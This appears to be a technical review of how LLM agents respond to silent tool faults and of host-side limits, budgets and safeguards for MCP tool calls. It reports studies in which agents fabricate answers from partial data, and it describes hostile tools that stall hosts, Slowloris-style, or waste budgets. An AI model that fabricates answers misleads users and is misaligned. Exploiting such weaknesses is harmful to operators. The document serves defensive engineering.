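Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated answers more often when they retried less. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs. Agents that retried it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%. The researchers attribute this pattern to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data at first contact without questioning it and bases its answer on it.

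The retry figures suggest that fabrication rarely follows a long series of retries, but they don't show that retrying prevents it. A call that returns half a table doesn't visibly fail, so runs with partial data mostly fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When the fault was a denied permission or a required login, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

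In 554 (91%) of the 609 runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call wouldn't have restored the data, because the fault in this test was persistent, so the agent had to notice the problem and take the other route.

The best evidence for the explanation is an experiment that changed only what the tool returned and kept the task and the failing call the same.

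| Tool response | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents got the right answer more often when the tool returned nothing than when it returned part of the data, presumably because an obvious gap led them to try the alternative route. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with an explicit denial, while the smallest Llama model fabricated in 37% and 33%, respectively.

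To study what a model could use to detect such faults, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured the probability Qwen3-8B assigned to different responses in a retail task. An error message was improbable by itself because it didn't look like a valid record. An otherwise valid record with a false payment identifier stood out only by comparison with earlier information. It became less probable in context in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier had already appeared, and in none of the six where it had not. An agent that receives half a revenue table likewise has nothing to compare it with, unless the expected number of rows has already appeared in its context.

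### How often agents notice a wrong value

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files and booking travel, in 1,920 trials with at most one deliberate fault each. Three kinds of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet kind kept the response in its normal form but changed its content, for example by altering a number or dropping an item from a list. The analysis excluded trials where the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

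Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms. The rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within one percentage point of one another, although the errors called for different responses. This suggests that agents react mostly to error messages and pay less attention to whether the content makes sense.

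The effect of faults on the final outcome is harder to judge because agents vary so much between runs. Two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task left the simulated environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a fault matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time for timeouts, 59.2% for renamed parameters and 60.4% for wrong values, all within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

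Wrong values therefore look almost harmless in Kraishan's study, while Kaynar and colleagues found that partial data was the most damaging fault. Kraishan compared what agents had changed in the environment, so an agent that left the files in order but told the user a wrong number counted as having recovered. Kaynar and colleagues graded the answer itself. The faults in Kraishan's study also occurred only once, so calling the tool again would return correct data. Kaynar and colleagues' results are more relevant for an agent whose main job is to report information.

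Quiet faults can also increase the resources a run uses. Streaks of three or more calls to the same tool were most common after a wrong value, occurring in 22.2% of trials. Streaks with identical arguments occurred in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials, depending on the fault, so a host that looks only for identical calls would miss most of the repetition. Kraishan gives no comparable figure for trials without a fault, so some of the repetition may be ordinary work.

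### Whether more reasoning helps

The two studies seem to give conflicting results on deliberation. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no reliable difference in recovery.

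Removing the reasoning from an agent leaves the model the same, whereas a reasoning model and its sibling also differ in their training. Only the Qwen pair, taken by itself, showed a clear difference in noticing faults, and one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, often wrote tool calls as ordinary text that the host didn't run. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it also counted as having missed it, which might penalise models that do most of their thinking beforehand.

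Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested the effect of extra reasoning within the same models. Two DeepSeek models attempted tasks with quiet faults in ToolMaze, the benchmark with broken tools. They completed 27 of 160 both with a reasoning allowance of 8,192 tokens and without one. Some written reasoning seems better than none, but an operator can't expect a reasoning model or a larger allowance to catch quiet faults.

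### Checking the answer against the data

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch fabrications with a monitor. Once an error had appeared, a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the run after every step and could advise the agent. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool response and recalculated totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. The monitoring model then checked only whether the agent had answered a different question from the one the user asked. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

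The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models gained most. The smaller model's rate of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, and the larger's rose from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. When code alone did the final check, recovery was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%.

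The code was important because the monitoring model was unreliable at assessing correctness. In an earlier version, the model classified each answer as fabricated or not. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The final check adds at most one model call, but the reviews during the run averaged 6.4 calls, compared with 11 steps by the agent. Each of those calls goes to a stronger model, so the monitor could cost more than an agent built on a cheap model.

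The monitor also helped least with partial data, where operators need it most. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code-only final check it was 40.7%. In 224 of the 324 runs, the monitor never acted, because partial data produces no error to trigger the reviews. The final check can't help much either. In the revenue example, the code would add up the same half of the table and get $32,000 again.

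Panthi and Abdelfattah check each tool response as it arrives against rules learned from normal responses, for example that a price is always positive or that a status is one of a few known values. When a response breaks a rule, the host passes it on unchanged and attaches a notice that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, this raised completion of ToolMaze tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The notice made no difference without the list of tools, so the agents apparently needed the alternatives more than the warning.

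In one comparison, this method added 7% to the cost of the runs, while a reviewing model added 498% and improved completion less. However, the method detects only what the rules cover. It caught about 46% of the faults that Panthi and Abdelfattah modelled on real incidents. For one of the two models, most of the missed faults were in ordinary text, where it detected only 6 of 27, compared with 25 of 30 in structured values. It would probably also miss a table cut in half if every remaining row were valid.

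Simple instructions did little to help agents handle faults that produce no error message. Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly where the tool had returned an explicit error. With partial data, where an agent may not notice the gap and so not apply the instruction, fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

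A more specific instruction worked much better in a different setting. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool responses in which the requested value was missing, redacted, out of date or visibly damaged. The model either made a claim the response couldn't support or gave a false excuse in 14.1% of cases. The rate dropped to 0.87% when the model first had to declare whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. The model could often recognise these failures once it had to check for them, but the same declaration probably wouldn't expose a table with missing rows.

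### Where quiet faults come from

Ordinary commercial services also fail without reporting an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a service for finding people at companies, which reported success in every case. A search for the job level "vp" found 28,417 people, while "vice_president" found none because the service doesn't use that term. When the company size was in the wrong format, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

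In full runs on such services, models detected the fault in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Li and colleagues work at Monid, which provides access to many such services through one interface, but the remedy they tested doesn't depend on its product. The models chose a wrong term in all 88 attempts when the tool's schema gave only examples of the accepted terms, and in none of 89 attempts when it listed them all.

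The software that connects an agent to a service can also remove data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, describes a tool that passes on two identifiers from a genome database and discards several others.

The host itself can do the same when it shortens long responses to save money. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) examined an agent that searches records of a computer's activity for the causes of faults. Its host cut every long response at a fixed number of characters. This damaged 3,827 of 11,189 responses, even though the largest input used less than 6% of the context window. Because the fields always came in the same order, the cut consistently removed the later ones. One field reached the model in 99.3% of the damaged responses and another in 4.7%.

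In a controlled test, Sehgal and colleagues found that cutting responses mostly led the agent to make more tool calls. The median rose from 53 to 68, and it was 76 in a version that put the fields in reverse order. The agent still identified the cause in all 15 runs because it could find the evidence in other ways. On a larger record where the evidence was in one place, the agent was right in three of six runs with complete responses and in none of five with cut ones. Eleven runs are too few to establish how much the cuts reduced accuracy.

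### Making missing data visible

The direct remedy is for the tool to report that data is missing. It can add a truncation marker, which notes that the response is incomplete, or a record count, which gives the total number of matching records. If the revenue tool had added "50 of 100 rows returned", the agent would have had a reason to fetch the rest or limit its claim.

Several experiments support this, though none repeats the revenue example with a row count added. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool labelled the response as an error. When the label reported success but the value was unusable, the rate of dishonest answers varied with the defect and reached as high as 45.3%. Responses that broke off before the requested value led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases. Truncation seems dangerous mainly when the remaining text looks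 like a complete answer.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested counts and notes directly. A user asked the agent to do something irreversible, such as cancelling a named person's reservation, when two records matched the name. The agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

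| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| The first match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% to 81% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When nothing signalled a second matching record, even the newest models almost always acted as if there were only one. A warning in the tool's response worked better than one in its description. However, a vague warning also stopped the models from acting when there was only one match. An exact count let them act when there was one match and hold back when there were two.

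A count often did not stop the earlier agents, and only seeing both records stopped most of them. Extra reasoning helped once a count was available. When Zhao and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%.

Truncation markers work better when they include guidance on the next step. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, found 518 truncation markers among 56,164 tool responses in published records of coding agents. The agent's next step was a narrower request in 76.9% of cases after a marker with guidance and 44.0% after a bare marker. The records came from two agent programs with their own markers, so other differences between the programs may explain part of the gap. The records also don't show whether the agents recovered the missing text.

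A mild warning next to plausible data may have very little effect. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) stripped a search index of the passages that answered a question, so the tool returned irrelevant ones. Three models declined to answer 24.4% of questions when given the irrelevant passages, and 83.7% when the passages were replaced with a message that the search had found nothing reliable. Keeping the passages and adding a low-confidence warning raised the share declined by about five percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rarely declined in either case and answered from memory, often wrongly. A model can't recall the contents of a private revenue table from memory, so a host may do better to withhold a response that it knows to be unusable.

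A marker is only as reliable as the software that writes it. A hostile tool can omit the count or give a false one. It can also prolong the run by always reporting that more records remain. The case for markers is strongest when the host cuts the data, because the host can report exactly what it removed. Yet in a survey of seven agent frameworks, Sehgal and colleagues found only one component that cut text at the end of a line and told the model it had done so.

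## Limits on each tool call, taken from web servers

Cutting a long response short is one of several limits that web servers have used for decades. Web servers mainly need protection from their callers, but an agent's host makes the calls itself, so it also needs protection from the responses. The table lists the limits in roughly the order they apply during a call.

| Limit | Failure it stops | Sign that it is too strict | Sign that it is too loose |
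|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute and calls in progress | One run uses up a shared quota or ties up the host | Normal runs wait or get refusals | Other runs on the account get refusals |
| Time to connect and total time | A tool that never finishes holds up the run | Many calls end exactly at the limit | Users wait minutes for a dead tool |
| Response size | One response fills the memory or the context | Useful answers arrive cut, or not at all | Memory use or input cost jumps after one call |
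| Decompressed size and nesting | A small file expands enormously | The host rejects legitimate files | The host crashes before the model reads anything |
| Format checks | Malformed data reaches the model | A harmless new field blocks every response | The agent treats an error page as data |
| Page size | A search returns a whole database | One list takes dozens of calls | Single pages exceed the size limit |
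| Number of retries | A brief outage ends the task | Short outages cause failed tasks | Calls to a failing service multiply |
| Circuit breaker | Every run waits for the same dead tool | A few errors block a healthy tool | Each run waits through every timeout again |
| Cache lifetime | Repeated calls use up a quota | The cache answers almost nothing | The agent reports old data |

### Rate and concurrency limits

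A rate limit caps the number of calls in a period, and a concurrency limit caps the number in progress at once. The number in progress is roughly the rate multiplied by the time each call takes. If a host's agents together make two calls a second to a tool that answers in half a second, about one call is in progress at any time. If the tool slows to 30 seconds and the rate stays the same, the number in progress rises to about 60. Each waiting call takes up a connection and some memory, so a slow tool can overload a host that limits only the rate.

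One user request to an agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so limiting user requests does little to limit tool calls. Separate limits for each run, each tool and the whole account keep one runaway job from using everyone's quota. When a call exceeds a limit, the host can often hold it for a few seconds and then send it. Passing the refusal to the model instead adds the cost of another model call, and the model may repeat the request.

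Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the MCP standard on web connections, makes it easier to limit individual tools. Each tool call must carry the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the main request. A gateway, a program that passes traffic between hosts and tool servers, can then set tighter limits on resource-heavy tools than on lighter ones. In a migration guide, CometAPI also suggests giving resource-heavy tools their own pool of workers so that they can't delay the lighter ones.

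A rate limit slows a runaway agent but doesn't stop it. With a limit of 60 calls a minute, the agent in the accounting incident could still have spent about $12,000 an hour, so the host also needs a limit on total spending.

### Why an idle timeout needs a deadline

A connection timeout limits how long the host tries to reach a server. A few seconds is usually enough. Once connected, the host can use an idle timeout, which ends the call if no data arrives for a set period, or a total deadline, which counts from the start of the call and never restarts.

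The Slowloris attack, which the security researcher Robert Hansen published in 2009, exploits web servers that rely on idle timeouts. The attacker opens many connections and sends a request over each one in tiny pieces, without finishing it. Every piece restarts the idle timer, so the server keeps waiting until it has no connections left for anyone else. The attack needs very little bandwidth.

A tool can do the same to a host by sending its response very slowly, either on purpose or because it is overloaded. Suppose the idle timeout is 30 seconds and the tool sends one character every 20 seconds. A response of 1,000 characters takes more than five hours without triggering the timeout. A total deadline of one minute would prevent this. Developers can easily miss the difference. In Requests, a popular Python library for web calls, the timeout setting limits the wait for more data, not the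 whole download.

Retries add to the wait. With a 30-second timeout, three attempts, and pauses of one and two seconds between them, a dead tool costs

3 × 30 + 1 + 2 = 93 seconds.

Ten such calls take 930 seconds, or 15.5 minutes, although no single attempt exceeds its limit. A deadline for the whole operation, including retries, prevents this. With a 45-second deadline, the first attempt takes 30 seconds, the pause takes one, and the second attempt gets the remaining 14.

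Long waits can also outlast the prompt cache, which makes the next model call cost more. With a two-minute timeout, the same three attempts can take 363 seconds, longer than the five-minute default lifetime of Anthropic's cache.

Some jobs need an hour. For those, a tool can return a job number immediately and let the host check on the job later. MCP has an official extension for this, called tasks. Ordinary code in the host can do the checking, so the model doesn't have to process its whole context again for each status check. The checking needs its own time limit, since a job may never finish.

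### Size, decompression and nesting

The host should count data as it arrives and close the connection when the total passes the limit. A server can declare the length of its response in advance, but it may omit the length or give a false one. If the host downloads the whole response before measuring it, it has already used the memory the limit was meant to protect.

A second, much smaller limit should apply to the text that enters the model's context. Most computers can easily handle a 5 MB response, but at about four characters per token, 5 MB of English text is roughly 1.25 million tokens, more than most models accept.

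Many responses arrive compressed, so the size limit has to apply to the decompressed data too. Gzip can shrink very repetitive text to about a thousandth of its size, so a 10 MB download can expand to about 10 GB. The host should count the data during decompression and stop at the limit. Archives can also contain other archives, so the host needs to limit how many levels it opens.

Deeply nested data causes a similar problem. Many programs parse it recursively, so a small file with thousands of levels can exhaust their stack memory. A limit on depth prevents this. These protections matter more for an agent than for most software, because an agent may open attachments, archives and web pages from strangers without anyone looking at them first.

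### Cutting, storing or summarising

When a response is within the host's memory limit but too long for the context, the host has three choices.

| Choice | What the model receives | What it may lose | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | The first part, or the beginning and end | Everything else, often the same fields each time | None, unless the agent calls again |
| Store outside the context | A short description and a way to read parts of the full response | Details that the agent doesn't think to look up | More tool calls, and disk space |
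| Summarise | A shorter version | Exact values, exceptions and anything that seemed minor | Another model call, unless ordinary code writes the summary |

Storing the response seems the best default for tables and logs, because the full data remains available if the agent needs it later. Ordinary code can also count or add up stored rows without putting them into the context. A tool can support this by returning an MCP resource link, an address the host can use to fetch the data later. The host must eventually delete stored responses, since several of the flaws that AgentDoS found came from files that agents never removed.

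Cutting output short takes little compute and suits text whose most useful part is in a known place. The cause of a failed build is often near the end of the log, so a host that keeps only the beginning may remove it. Summarising suits prose, where the agent needs only the main points. It is a poor choice for identifiers, amounts and error codes, because a small change makes them useless.

### Format checks and paging

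A format check compares a response with the tool's schema. It catches problems such as a web error page returned in place of a record. Ordinary software would probably crash on such a page, but a model may read it and continue.

The tool's developer usually writes the schema, so a hostile developer can write one that allows responses of any length. The host needs size limits that don't depend on the schema. Checking data against a complicated schema can also take a lot of computing time. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends limiting a schema's depth, its number of parts or the time spent on each check. It forbids software from automatically fetching missing parts of a schema over the network.

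With paging, a tool returns a fixed number of records and a way to request more. A person browsing a website rarely looks past the first page, but an agent may read every page, and each one requires another model call. Suppose a search finds 300 records of 50 tokens each, and the agent starts with 3,000 tokens of input.

| How the agent gets the records | Total input tokens | Charged as, with caching |
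|---|---|---|
| First page of 20 only | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| All 300 in one response | 21,000 | 22,800 |
| All 300 in 15 pages | 168,000 | 37,500 |

Paging cuts the input by two thirds if the first page is enough, but multiplies it by eight if the agent needs every record. It works best when the tool also lets the agent filter, sort or count, so it rarely has to read every page. If a task needs all the records, the host can fetch the pages itself and store them outside the context.

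### Retries that multiply

Retries work well against occasional errors. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, three attempts all fail 0.1% of the time, and a run of 100 calls has about a 90% chance of succeeding, compared with almost none without retries. At a 30% failure rate, the run has only about a 6% chance with three attempts per call, so retries can't make up for a tool that fails that often.

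The pauses between attempts should grow, for example from one second to two and then four, to give the service time to recover. They should also be partly random. If 1,000 scheduled runs lose the same service at the same moment and all retry exactly one second later, the service gets 1,000 requests at once as it restarts. If each run instead waits a random time of up to ten seconds, the service gets about 100 requests a second.

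Retries can multiply when several programs each make their own. Suppose the package lookup server tries the registry up to three times, the host calls the lookup server up to three times, and the model requests the lookup up to three times. One question can then produce

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests

to a registry that is already struggling. A fourth layer would make it 81. Usually only one layer should retry, preferably the one closest to the failing service, while the others pass the error on. An agent adds a layer that ordinary software doesn't have, because the model can decide to repeat a call by itself. That layer is also the most expensive, because the model rereads its whole context for each repeat, while a retry by the host costs no tokens at all.

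Timeouts also have to be coordinated across layers. If the host stops waiting after 30 seconds but the lookup server keeps trying for 93, the host may start a second attempt while the first is still running. The outer layer should either wait longer than the inner one or pass it the remaining time.

Repeating a call helps only if the failure is temporary. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared recovery methods on 100 tasks with deliberately faulty tools. A program that only retried completed 94.5% of the tasks, while one that matched its response to the kind of failure, such as by repairing bad arguments or refreshing old data, completed 98.8%. When each program had only one chance to recover, the rates were 85.3% and 94.0%. Suresh Babu and Agrawal designed both the faults and the remedies,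 so the benefit is probably smaller for unanticipated failures.

### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up a package and setting an order's status to "shipped" are idempotent, but charging a customer $100 is not.

An idempotency key makes such an action safe to repeat. For the $100 charge, it works as follows:

1. The host creates a unique key for the charge and saves it before the first attempt.
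2. The host sends the key with the request, and the billing service records it before it charges the customer.
3. If no confirmation arrives, the host sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key and returns the result of the first charge instead of making another.

The service has to record the key at the start. If it waited until the charge was complete, a second request could arrive in the meantime and also go through. This matters for agents because even the strongest models in Li's experiments often sent a request again while it was still in progress.

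The host should supply the idempotency key, because a model that writes the request again may generate a new one. The host also has to determine whether two identical requests from the model are one payment or two. If it makes a new key for every tool call, a repeated request looks like a second purchase. A key based on the underlying business record, such as the invoice number, is usually safer because both requests then count as the same payment. The service also has to store keys for longer than any run might wait before retrying.

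MCP's own request numbers can't serve as the key. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version removed the option to resume a broken response, so the request is lost and the client must send it again under a new number. The key therefore has to be sent with the tool's ordinary arguments, and the tool has to support it. CometAPI's guide gives similar advice for tools that stop to ask the user for more information. The host answers by sending the original request again, so a tool that has already made a purchase could make it twice.

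### Circuit breakers and caches

A circuit breaker counts recent failures and blocks further calls once the count passes a threshold. After a set time, perhaps a minute, it lets one test call through and returns to normal if it succeeds. In the earlier example, ten calls to a dead tool took 15.5 minutes. If a circuit breaker blocks the tool after three failed attempts in a row, the first call still takes 93 seconds, but the other nine fail immediately while the block lasts. The model can then try another tool or tell the user.

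A circuit breaker should count only failures that suggest a problem with the service. If it counted invalid arguments or denied permissions, one agent making bad calls could block the tool for everyone. A breaker can't detect faults that produce no error, such as a tool returning only half a table.

When the breaker blocks a tool, leaving the tool in the list that the model sees and returning a short error takes less computation than removing it. Tool descriptions normally come near the start of the input, so removing one usually invalidates the prompt cache for everything after it.

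A response cache, unlike prompt caching, stores what a tool returned and reuses it when the same call comes in. This saves tool quota and waiting time, and the cache can supply an older answer during an outage. It doesn't save context, because the stored response still goes into the model's input. Caching probably helps most across runs that look up the same things, since an agent that calls the same tool repeatedly within a run usually varies the arguments.

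Caching the wrong response can create new failures. If the host caches a status check, an agent waiting for a job may see "still running" long after the job has finished. If it caches a list of charges, an agent checking whether a payment went through may find nothing and pay again. The host should cache only information that changes slowly, and discard it after any action that could change it. The current version of MCP requires servers to state how long their lists of tools and resources stay fresh and whether different users may share a cached copy. The requirement doesn't cover the results of tool calls, so the host's developer has to decide which of those to cache.

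### What the MCP specification requires

The July 2026 specification distinguishes requirements ("must"), recommendations ("should") and options ("may"). The rules on time and call limits come mostly from the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, *Tools* and *Progress* (all 2026).

| Subject | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Servers limit the rate of tool calls | Required |
| Rate limits | Both sides limit the rate of progress notices | Recommended |
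| Timeouts | Every request has a timeout | Recommended |
| Timeouts | Progress notices restart the timer | Optional |
| Timeouts | A maximum applies regardless of progress notices | Recommended |
| Cancellation | The sender cancels a request that times out | Recommended |
| Cancellation | On a web connection, the server treats a disconnection as cancellation | Required |
| Cancellation | The server stops work on a cancelled request | Recommended |

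The specification gives no numbers for these limits. A host can follow every requirement and still wait forever, because timeouts are only a recommendation. The one required rate limit is the server's responsibility, and a hostile server can ignore it. The security rules for tools set no maximum response size.

Progress notices can recreate the Slowloris problem, because the host may restart its timer each time a server reports progress on a long job. The reported number must keep rising, but the server doesn't have to give a total, so it can report progress indefinitely. The specification therefore also recommends a maximum time. Progress notices are still useful for legitimate tools. Glama's *mcp-timeout-demo*, a listing for a small demonstration tool, describes how Claude Code stopped healthy calls that had been silent for too long. The tool avoids this by reporting progress regularly,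 and it stops at a set limit of at most ten minutes.

Cancelling a request doesn't undo work already done. The cancellation may arrive after the work is complete, and a server may ignore it if the work can't be stopped. Server software differs in how it handles a lost connection. In the official C# library, described in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, a disconnection cancels the running tool if the server keeps no sessions. If the server keeps sessions, cancellation is tied to the end of the session, so the tool may keep running after the host disconnects.

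### What hosts and frameworks do by default

Claude Code's limit on tool responses is among the most clearly documented. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows a warning when an MCP response exceeds 10,000 tokens. NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits* gives the maximum as 25,000 tokens. Users can change this maximum.

*How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code*, a help page from Xpoz, which sells a social media search tool, reproduces the error that Claude Code returns when a tool response exceeds the limit. Claude Code had rejected a response of 25,013 tokens with a message that recommended paging or filters. The message included the exact size, so Claude Code had evidently received the whole response before rejecting it. This kind of limit protects the context, but the host still needs a limit on incoming data to protect its memory.

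Xpoz's tool already split its results into pages of 100 records, and Xpoz's *Claude Code doesn't return results* advises users to raise the limit to 100,000 tokens and set the timeout to two minutes. This may well make the tool work better, but the user pays for the longer responses. On Claude Opus 5.5, a 100,000-token response that stays in the context for nine more model calls costs about $0.66 with caching, while a 25,000-token response costs about $0.17. A smaller page would avoid both the error and the extra cost.

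The sample settings on the same help page contain an extra zero, which turns the two-minute timeout into 20 minutes. Anyone who copied them would probably notice only when a tool stopped responding. A timeout that is too short is easier to notice. Anthropic notes that older versions of Claude Code could misread scientific notation, turning a timeout of 1e6 milliseconds into 1 millisecond. Nearly every call would then have failed immediately.

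Frameworks differ more in how they handle errors. Woo and colleagues surveyed their documentation in October 2026:

| Framework | What it provides for failed tool calls |
|---|---|
| Google's Agent Development Kit | An add-on that retries up to three times and gives the model guidance |
| LangChain | Add-ons for handling tool errors and for retrying |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A function that turns the error into a message for the model, which developers can change |
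| Claude Code | A way for users to add information after a failed call |

Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these features, so there is little basis for preferring one framework's approach. An operator who combines features should count the total attempts. If Google's add-on runs on top of a tool server that also retries, the attempts multiply as in the example with 27 requests.

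### Few safeguards in public MCP code

Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software, collected through March 2026, for four kinds of safeguard: limits on tokens or context, rate of use, number of turns or tool calls, and spending. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) contained any of them. Of these, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four. Manual checks of 20 repositories with a safeguard and 20 without one found no errors, so the search seems to have been accurate by its own definitions.

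The result is weak evidence about how well agents are protected, because most of these limits belong in the host. A tool server receives individual calls, without information about how full the context is, how many other tools the run has used or what the model costs. Claude Code's 25,000-token limit, for example, is in the host, so a search of tool servers would miss it. A company may also set its rate limits in a gateway or in its cloud provider's settings, outside any public code.

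The search also left out timeouts and general controls on the pace of requests. Zhang and colleagues found such controls in three of the 80 repositories they examined more closely after counting them as having no safeguard, but did not change the count. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many servers meet MCP's requirement to limit the rate of tool calls. It does suggest that an operator who installs a public tool server should assume it has no limits on tokens, turns or spending, and a hostile server would have no reason to include any.

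## Budgets for the whole run

A run can stay within every per-call limit and still cost far too much. Suppose a host cuts each tool response to 10,000 tokens, and an agent starts with 3,000 tokens of input and makes 100 model calls. If every response reaches the limit and stays in the context, the model processes 49.8 million input tokens in total. On Claude Opus 5.5, that costs about $199 without caching and about $15 with it. Capping the total requires adding up the cost of every call and stopping the run when it reaches the budget.

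### Why the host has to keep the account

The model is poorly suited to do this because a hostile tool can write into its context and, even without an attacker, models are poor judges of how much a task will require. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without a budget, then replayed it up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible.

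In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. The ranges they gave contained the true figure about half the time at best. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually predicted failure only in the last fifth. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating. Newer models may estimate better, but a spending limit shouldn't depend on that.

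The host also has to count calls that the agent did not request, such as summaries of old context, reviews by a monitoring model and the work of sub-agents. The Claude Code loop that cost one user $235 apparently consisted largely of such summaries. A budget in dollars should also include any fees that tools charge.

### How a cap turns high costs into unfinished tasks

A cap prevents runaway costs but can leave tasks unfinished, which is the central dilemma and one that Zhang and colleagues also describe. A larger budget makes it harder for a tool to stop a task but raises the possible loss. Suppose a task normally costs $0.10 and the budget is $0.30. The operator can't lose more than $0.30 per run, but a tool that wastes just over $0.20 makes the task fail. If the operator raises the budget to $1, the tool has to waste just over $0.90 to make the task fail, but at 1,000 runs a day, the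 largest possible daily loss rises from $300 to $1,000.

The operator can use records of normal runs to set the budget slightly above the cost of the most expensive legitimate tasks. Separate budgets for short and long tasks also help, since a budget large enough for a two-hour job lets an attacker waste a lot on a two-minute one. More elaborate designs mostly try to make a given budget harder to waste.

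### Reserving before spending

A host that checks the budget after each call detects an overrun only after the provider has charged for it. To avoid this, the host can add the input tokens to the maximum output before each call to get the most tokens the call could use. If that many are available, the host sets them aside and makes the call. Afterwards it records the actual use and returns the rest to the budget.

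With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the account might look like this:

| Event | Spent | Set aside | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is partway through the task | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| A call that may need 38,000 begins | 60,000 | 38,000 | 2,000 |
| The call ends after using 31,000 | 91,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| The host refuses a call that may need 35,000 | 91,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

The run can't exceed its budget as long as no call uses more than the host reserved for it, even when calls run in parallel. With 40,000 tokens available, two parallel calls that may need 25,000 each would both pass a check that looks only at past spending, and together they could use 50,000. A host that reserves tokens before starting each call would refuse one of them.

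The last 9,000 tokens in the example may be of little use. If the next call has 31,000 tokens of input, the agent can't write even a one-sentence explanation to the user within the budget unless the host shortens the context. The host can avoid an abrupt ending by reserving part of the budget at the start for a closing report, or by having ordinary code list what the agent completed.

Sometimes the host can't tell how much of the budget a call used, for example because the connection dropped. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, returns the reserved amount only if it is certain that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it deducts the full reserved amount. This may overstate the call's usage, but it protects the budget limit.

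Khan tested how much the timing of the budget check matters. Six setups ran the same task, which kept retrying, with a cap of $0.02. Three limited the number of turns, and two tracked the cost after each call. These five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's own software, which reserves budget before each call, never did. The cost trackers allowed one call too many. The turn limits did worse because they count calls regardless of price. In a related test, they let spending exceed the cap by up to about 14 times its amount.

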